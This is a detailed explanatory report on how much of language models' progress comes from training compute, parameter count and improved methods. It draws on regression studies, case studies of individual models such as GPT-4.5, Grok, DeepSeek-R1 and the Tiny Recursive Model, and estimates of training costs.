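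The next table shows how much these choices matter. It keeps the slope at 0.79 and compares each model with Llama 2 70B.

| Top model and assumed compute | Log-odds from compute | Total change in log-odds | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (the study's figure) | 2.9 | 2.5 | More than 100% |
| GPT-4.5, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (ten times GPT-4) | 1.9 | 2.5 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (total parameters) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 81% |
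| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (active parameters) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 26% |

(The study prints a total of 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3 as well, but the two scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply 1.8.)

With the lower figure for GPT-4.5, compute still accounts for three-quarters of the improvement. GPT-4.5 also no longer looks unusually inefficient, since its individual effect shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.3. For DeepSeek-V3, compute accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement, so the check without LifeArchitect.ai's figures no longer supports the main result. These corrections are rough, because correcting the compute of every model in the data would also change the slope, and might make it steeper.

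The researchers' other checks are more reassuring about the regression as a whole. The results barely changed when they replaced the log-odds with differently shaped curves, divided time into quarters, or used a smooth trend instead of periods. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share of the top score was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress on that benchmark was equivalent to using 11 times the compute, and the gap between a company's efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. None of these checks addresses errors in the compute figures for the top models.

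MMLU-Pro is also a single benchmark. That probably matters less, because Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with its capabilities index, although the index includes those same benchmarks.

### Reasoning models

The study excludes models that reason at length before answering, because its data don't record how much compute they use to reason. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded models, including OpenAI's o1, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

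Leaving them out matters more now than it did in the period the study covers. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new training methods could reach the same performance with about one-tenth of the pre-training compute. It also notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year.

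Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Compute alone would not easily explain such a large difference. The finding of an 80% to 90% share therefore applies to an earlier kind of model.

### Other estimates of the same split

Ho and colleagues took the opposite approach, measuring efficiency and treating compute as the remainder. On their scale, a model's capability rises linearly with the logarithm of its training compute. They took the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168 per unit of natural logarithm, so five times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of capability.

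They then estimated that better methods alone would raise the frontier by about 0.30 units a year. Adding the 0.27 from compute gives 0.57, very close to the frontier's actual rise of 0.55 units a year. By this estimate, compute and better methods each supplied about half of the progress. The uncertainty is large because the three Llama generations gave quite different slopes. Better methods could have added anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

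The coefficients from the two studies are fairly compatible, even though this result seems to contradict the 88%. If compute grows fivefold a year, the slope of 0.79 adds 0.55 to the log-odds each year. Shared progress of 0.69 over about 1.6 years adds 0.43 a year, so compute accounts for 56% of the two combined. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the 5,000-fold increase in compute that the frontier comparison assumes.

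Two simpler analyses find a similar benefit from compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and about 17 more on MATH Level 5, though the MATH results were noisier. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models from 2024 and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 performed as well as the trend predicted or better.

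*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different performance metric, the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by the testing group METR. Task length and training compute have grown at nearly the same rate. By itself, this is weak evidence that compute explains performance, because many other things about AI grew over the same years.

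As in the historical counts, the companies with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, so a regression can attribute to compute what better methods achieved, or the reverse. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the economist Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could have inflated one earlier estimate of efficiency gains about tenfold. The developer effects in the regression on 809 models partly address this by adjusting for OpenAI being consistently better than average, but they don't adjust for a company saving its newest methods and best data for its largest model.

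Some gains may fit neither category. If an improvement works better at large scale, as the transformer did in controlled experiments, its benefit appears only when developers also add compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by letting the slope differ between periods. The slope rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and then to 0.80, which is consistent with the effect, but the change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

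### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer choosing a budget may care more about what a very good team could achieve than about the average model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 models that they tested themselves. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated score was about 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

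They then checked whether a limit fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models above the limit was within two percentage points of what they expected. So over the months they compared, up to March 2025, better methods did little to raise the best MMLU-Pro score available for a given amount of compute. This is consistent with the regression on 809 models, which showed no shared progress after mid-2024, although both studies rely largely on the same leaderboard. On mathematics, the limit kept rising, mainly for models with a lot of compute.

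The best results after further training rose with compute much more consistently than results straight after pre-training did. Among models that had only been pre-trained, those with more compute quite often scored below those with less.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a version that uses parameter count and release date instead of compute. Between the start and end of their data, the score that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3% to about 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to about 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead. MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge, so this matches the evidence that small models have caught up in reasoning much faster than in factual recall.

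### Studies that measure parameters

Most of the results above concern compute. Studies that use parameter counts directly are smaller, and they also find that size helps.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open-weight models could keep track of a character's false belief. Its regression included parameters, training tokens and whether the developer had trained the model to follow instructions. Together these explained 44% of the variation in scores, but only the number of parameters had a statistically significant effect. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 percentage points. Still, the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same OLMo 2 family.

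The link was stronger in *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial certification exams. Across nine open-weight models, the correlation between total parameters and score was 0.82, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in scores. Most models' errors came mainly from missing knowledge, which may be why size mattered so much. But a DeepSeek model beat three models with about twice its parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points more than Kimi K3. The two Kimi models both have 2.8 trillion parameters and differ only in their later training.

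*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) estimated how much such differences in design matter. In a sample of 92 open models, predictions of performance improved by 3% to 28%, depending on the task, when they used features such as the mix of training text as well as model size and token count. *Small models, big threats* (2026) analyzed more than 5,000 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and found that the number of parameters needed to reach one fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

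In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the rank correlation between model size and summary quality was only 0.45. The 17 medium and large models did similarly well, while the 22 small ones ranged from joint second place to last. A user could therefore be fairly sure that a large model would summarize well, but would need to test a small one first.

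## Individual models that fit the pattern and models that break it

If the regression on 809 models is roughly right, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same company and period will still score lower about one time in eight. We should therefore expect some famous exceptions, and famous examples can't confirm or refute the general pattern.

A single huge model that ranks low is enough to show that size doesn't guarantee a lead, and if a tiny model beats much larger ones on some test, good results on that test don't require size. Readers can't judge from such cases how common they are, because people mostly write about the models that surprised them. The cases are more useful for working out why a model did better or worse than its size would suggest.

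### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model. The paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that it set several records. GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with the previous best of 68%. It was given a few examples in its prompt and had no further training for the task.

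GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, which was far below the record. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored about 89. Google had trained T5 further on those tasks, and this mattered more than GPT-3's sixteenfold advantage in size.

GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, fits the pattern better. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared it with the best earlier systems on seven academic benchmarks, including systems built for a single benchmark, and GPT-4 outscored them on six. On MMLU it scored 86.4%, against 75.2% for a 540-billion-parameter Google model. The exception was DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, where GPT-4 scored 80.9% and a far smaller specialized system scored 88.4%.

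By the usual estimates, GPT-4 had ten times GPT-3's parameters but more than 60 times its training compute, and it followed three more years of research into training methods. Its success supports the claim that more compute makes models better at least as well as the claim that more parameters do.

### Anthropic's larger tier

In 2026 Anthropic began selling a tier of models above Opus, until then its most capable line. The new tier has two names, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards that make it suitable for general release. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so price is the main public hint that the new tier is larger.

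| Release (2026) | Model | Price per million output tokens | Result at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 | $50 | State of the art on nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic tested |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | $25 | State of the art on some coding and office-work tests |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | More than $40 | First on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | $20 | First on a later version of the index |
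| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | $40 | First on the current version |

The more expensive tier took the lead three times, and twice a newer, cheaper model soon caught up. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) named Opus 4.8 as the company's most capable model after these two. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price. It also reported that Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a coding test, but trailed Mythos 5 on cybersecurity.

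Fable 5.1 led for even less time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reported on September 1 that it ranked first, and three weeks later Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, as its equal on most work. Opus 5.5 also matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so the upper tier had lost its clearest remaining advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* ranks the model first of 212, with a score of 58.

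According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet 5.5 came second overall on the index, two points behind Opus 5.5. It also wrote more tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured, so it seems to have made up for a smaller size partly by writing more.

The most likely explanation for the alternation is that Anthropic's training methods improved quickly. Better methods let a cheaper model match the previous expensive one, and then the next expensive model benefited from them too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2, the latest model, a score of 65, seven points more than Opus 5.5 scored in October on an almost identical version of the index. Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13 for similar models.

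An index score doesn't show which tasks those seven points matter for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic described Fable 5 similarly in June, saying that its lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task.

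Price is a weak indicator of a model's size, though. Fable 5 cost exactly twice as much as Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 costs exactly twice as much as Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic cut both prices by a fifth in between. The constant ratio looks more like a pricing decision than a reflection of parameter counts. The Fable models are probably larger, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

### M6: ten trillion parameters and very little training

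Alibaba's 2021 model M6 is the clearest case of a huge model that wasn't the state of the art. It had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, and was for a time the largest pre-trained model in the world. TMTPost notes that training it took about 1% of the energy GPT-3 needed, and says its ability didn't match its size.

Its hardware shows why. Suppose that each of Alibaba's 512 chips was an Nvidia A100, the best chip then on sale, and ran for the full ten days at its theoretical peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total would be:

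512 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 864,000 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than half of GPT-3's training compute, and real training runs fall well below the theoretical peak. Alibaba fitted so many parameters onto so few chips by making the model extremely sparse and keeping part of it in the host computers' ordinary memory. The training run was far too small to make good use of those parameters.

TMTPost also estimates the compute a modern model of that size might need. With 1 trillion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the usual rule gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 600 times as much as M6 could have used. M6 is therefore an exception to the claim about parameters but is consistent with the claim about compute.

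### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

GPT-4.5 is a harder case, because OpenAI gave it a lot of compute as well, probably around ten times as much as GPT-4. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, many people were disappointed, according to Transformer. OpenAI's announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
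|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, so the extra scale helped. But training to reason raised mathematics scores much more, and o3-mini, which was trained this way, cost $4.40 per million output tokens, against $150 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was better at factual recall, answering four times as many questions correctly as o3-mini. This agrees with the evidence from open-weight models that recall depends on size much more than reasoning does.

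GPT-4.5 may also have been worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model that didn't reason at length. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought so and saw it as a disaster. This is an outsider's belief about what OpenAI thought, so it is weak evidence compared with the published scores.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth never received a rank. In April 2025, while the model was still in training, Meta said it had nearly 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the amount it gave for the Llama 4 family, the rule gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. That would make Behemoth, unlike M6, large in both parameters and training compute.

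Meta reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and two other large models on several science and mathematics tests, but the comparison left out models trained to reason. One of those, DeepSeek-R1, scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while Behemoth scored 95.0%. Meta didn't release Behemoth, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it in favor of a closed model.

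Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs. A developer can therefore benefit from a disappointing large model even if no customer ever uses it.

### The Grok line

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has relied on scale more openly than its rivals. Grok 4 topped several rankings when it came out in July 2025, but GPT-5 overtook it within about a month. According to Transformer, xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Epoch AI also thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

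The sizes Musk and xAI have given since then don't rise steadily. The figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4 imply about 3 trillion parameters each. By June 2026 the model xAI was running for its users had only about 500 billion, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), and xAI had just finished training a successor with 1.5 trillion. Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

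The Grok line's best results of 2026 came in August, from Grok 4.6. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, which tests tool use and multi-step tasks, tying Claude Opus 5 for first place. The same outlet's *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task* (2026) gives it 70.8% on CursorBench, a coding test, against 70.5% for Claude Fable 5, which cost six times as much per task. The CursorBench lead is too small to mean much, and Musk circulated both results. The dates are consistent with xAI having built Grok 4.6 on its 1.5-trillion-parameter model. If it did, these results came from a model half the size of Grok 4.

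Grok 4.8 was bigger and took longer. In mid-September Musk judged the previous version, Grok 4.7, roughly as capable as Opus 5, and expected Grok 4.8 to finish training that week. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 eight days later. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that on November 10 Musk conceded that the still unreleased Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Opus 5.5. He said the same day that it had only just moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) attributes the delay partly to xAI rewriting the software it uses for reinforcement learning and for running its models.

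Musk's concession is a forecast about an unfinished model that had no published benchmark scores. But it points to a disadvantage that scaling laws leave out. A slow training run can delay a model that would have led the field in September until December, when it has to compete with stronger ones.

Grok 5 can't yet be counted as fitting or breaking the pattern, because xAI hasn't released it. Musk announced it in November 2025 as a 6-trillion-parameter model and predicted that it would be the smartest AI on every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April, Musk mentioned two models in training, with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, without saying which would become Grok 5. In November, he guessed that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 in two or three months. It still wasn't out by early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI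 news outlet 新智元.

Grok 5 isn't yet evidence for or against large models. xAI hasn't published its final size, active parameters or training compute. Even a good result would be hard to attribute to size, because xAI has changed its software and plans to add 25 years of SpaceX engineering data to the training text. Access to chips doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since the data center training Grok 5 also supplies computing power to Anthropic under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

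### DeepSeek-R1 against o1

In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 became the best-known example of a cheaper model that caught up with the frontier. OpenAI's o1 was then the leading reasoning model on the market. Guo and colleagues compared the two in their paper on R1:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
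| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The results support calling R1 about as good as o1 at mathematics and coding, but not better than o1. R1's wins were very narrow. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one question. Its losses were larger, and the largest by far was in factual recall.

R1 may have more parameters than o1. R1 has 671 billion. OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's size, but Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, and estimates for GPT-4o range from about 200 to 390 billion. R1 probably used less training compute, though. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. R1 is therefore good evidence that a developer can match a leading model with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, but not that it can do so with fewer parameters.

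DeepSeek also benefited from coming after OpenAI, which had already shown that training a model to reason at length worked. Several other developers followed within months. DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's best public model for eleven days, until OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 87.3% on the AIME at its highest setting.

DeepSeek has not been as close since. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index in October, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Part of that increase comes from the change of tests, since 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, and developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. In November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was a further 13 points behind the best open-weight model.

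### What a distilled model owes to its teacher

DeepSeek used R1 to make several much smaller models that were also surprisingly good. It had R1 generate about 800,000 worked answers, then trained existing models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to reproduce them. This is called distillation, though Epoch AI considers the word inaccurate for training on a model's written answers. In the original technique, the small model learns from the probabilities the large one assigns to all possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone.

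Epoch AI puts the amount of text at around 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so distillation added about 0.02% more text. These are the results that Epoch AI gives, with total parameters added:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
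| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model has a twentieth of R1's total parameters but scores only 7 points lower on the AIME, while the smallest model scores 51 points lower. The gap depends heavily on the test: the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA.

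To test whether a small model could do as well without R1, Guo and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and none of R1's answers. It scored 47.0% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, which was 26 points below the version distilled from R1. Much of the distilled model's success at competition mathematics therefore depended on a large model that somebody had already paid for.

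Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary just as widely. Epoch AI finds that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models would to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH scores. The savings look smaller across many benchmarks. Olmo 3, an open model whose makers used distillation as one of several methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

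OpenAI's "mini" models suggest something similar. They are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. That figure understates GPT-5's advantage, because most everyday questions are too easy to show a difference between the two. The mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

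Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. A distilled model may also be tuned to a few well-known benchmarks and do worse elsewhere. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so imitating a teacher may not be enough. Distillation can help a developer narrow the gap, but it requires a teacher that someone has already trained.

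### A seven-million-parameter puzzle solver

The Tiny Recursive Model was trained without a teacher model. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, described it in *Less is More* (2025). It has 7 million parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 has almost 100,000 times as many. The smaller model's best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

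The model is a tiny network, with only two layers, that runs repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and a list of numbers that it uses as a scratchpad. At each stage, it updates the scratchpad several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses the scratchpad to revise the draft. Repeating these stages gives the network many more steps of calculation than a single pass through its two layers would.

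The tiny model scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general model that scored 37% and 4.9%. But the same paper lists Grok 4, one of the largest models of the time, at 66.7% and 16.0%, so the tiny model didn't hold the record on either version even then. The record on the newer ARC-AGI-3 also went to a large general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

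The comparison with Gemini was also between very different systems. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the tiny model on grid puzzles and about a thousand altered copies of each one, with the colors swapped or the grid rotated. The training set included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to those puzzles. Unlike Gemini, the model can't read sentences or write code. That limitation hardly matters to someone who needs to solve one well-defined kind of puzzle, and a university could easily afford to train a model this small.

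A similar idea has now reached large language models. In early December 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and passes each token through some of its layers more than once. According to 新智元, it performs about as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Looped models like this use some of their parameters several times for each token, so the usual rule for estimating training compute from parameter count would give too low a figure, the opposite of the error for mixture-of-experts models.

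## What it costs to build and run a leading model

Training one leading model takes chip time worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying among the leaders costs far more, because a company also has to pay its staff, run experiments before the final training run and run its models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

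### From operations to dollars

Developers pay for chips by the hour, so pricing a training run means converting its compute into chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilization is the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

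A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is near the top of the range for GPT-4.5. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% utilization.

1. 5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds
2. 1.25 × 10¹² / 3,600 = 347 million chip-hours
3. 347 million × $2 = about $690 million

A developer with 100,000 of these chips would finish in about 145 days.

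The result depends a lot on the last two inputs. For two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those assumptions, the same run would cost from $600 million to $2.8 billion.

Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text, and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, each operation costs four times as much as in the example. Two models with the same training compute can therefore cost quite different amounts to train.

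How much a larger model adds to the bill depends on what happens to the training text. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens needs about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it can serve as the starting point:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 trillion | 42 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ | $0.7 billion |
| Twice the size, same text | 4 trillion | 42 trillion | 1 × 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion |
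| Twice the size, twice the text | 4 trillion | 84 trillion | 2 × 10²⁷ | $2.8 billion |
| Twice the total parameters, same active parameters | 2 trillion | 42 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ | $0.7 billion or somewhat more |

A developer who follows Hoffmann's advice and increases the training text in proportion to model size pays about four times as much for training each time the size doubles. Better chips offset some of this increase. If chips keep doing 49% more work per dollar each year, the cost of training the larger model will fall to the original amount in about three and a half years.

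In the last row, the developer only adds experts to a sparse model. The amount of arithmetic barely changes, but the chips need more memory and spend more time exchanging data.

### The trend to 2023 and the billion-dollar forecast

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the standard history of training costs. It covers 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out.

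Their preferred measure counts the cost of a training run's electricity and the value its hardware loses during the run. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. A chip that cost $30,000, including its share of the server and network, would lose about $8,300 in its first year, or 94 cents an hour. Rental prices also cover buildings, idle time and the owner's profit, and estimates based on them were about twice as high on average.

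By the preferred measure, the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the data, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. But buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, twenty times as much. A developer that can't rent enough chips has to raise the larger sum before training starts, even if it later uses the hardware for something else.

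On average, the AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%.

Staff costs matter more when the calculation covers a model's whole development. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for only 2% to 6%. The staff figures include company shares. Without them, the range falls to 19% to 33%. OpenAI credited 25 contributors on GPT-3 and 284 on GPT-4, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so spending on staff and hardware grew roughly together.

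These estimates are rough, and Cottier and colleagues could check very few of them against real bills. Meta's team recorded a cost of about $2 million for OPT-175B, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the preferred method gave $700,000.

If training costs kept growing 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they would reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027, about 3.8 years later ($40 million × 2.4^3.8). Cottier and colleagues concluded that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027, and that only the best-funded organizations could then pay for them.

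*The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive training run to date, using the same kind of measure and 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, whereas the forecast trend would have put it at about 18 times. Tenfold growth since GPT-4 is about 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of the original range. At that pace, the first billion-dollar run would arrive in late 2027.

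The chart covers only models for which Epoch AI has a cost estimate, so a more expensive training run may be missing. Epoch AI's other growth figure for frontier language models is 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the record would have passed $2 billion by July. Either growth has slowed since GPT-4 or the chart omits some of the largest training runs.

If estimates based on rental prices are still about twice those from the preferred measure, a $400 million run would cost around $800 million to rent. The forecast looks about right, though perhaps a year early.

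### How little of the money goes on the final run

DeepSeek's $5.576 million bill for DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a cheap training run. The figure is believable, because dividing the model's compute by the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, a little below the speed in the worked example. But the bill covers only the final run and excludes researchers' pay, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's annual budget, which covers a whole company.

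Denain and Wu estimated how much of a company's research compute goes on the final runs behind its released models:

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

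The remainder pays for experiments at various scales, AI-generated training text, and models that the company never releases. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI based it on press reports of $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending.

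MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. All three shares are measured in money. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times. Part of the gap comes from what they counted, because a company's research compute also goes toward future models. But the gap still suggests that the older estimates of total development cost were too low.

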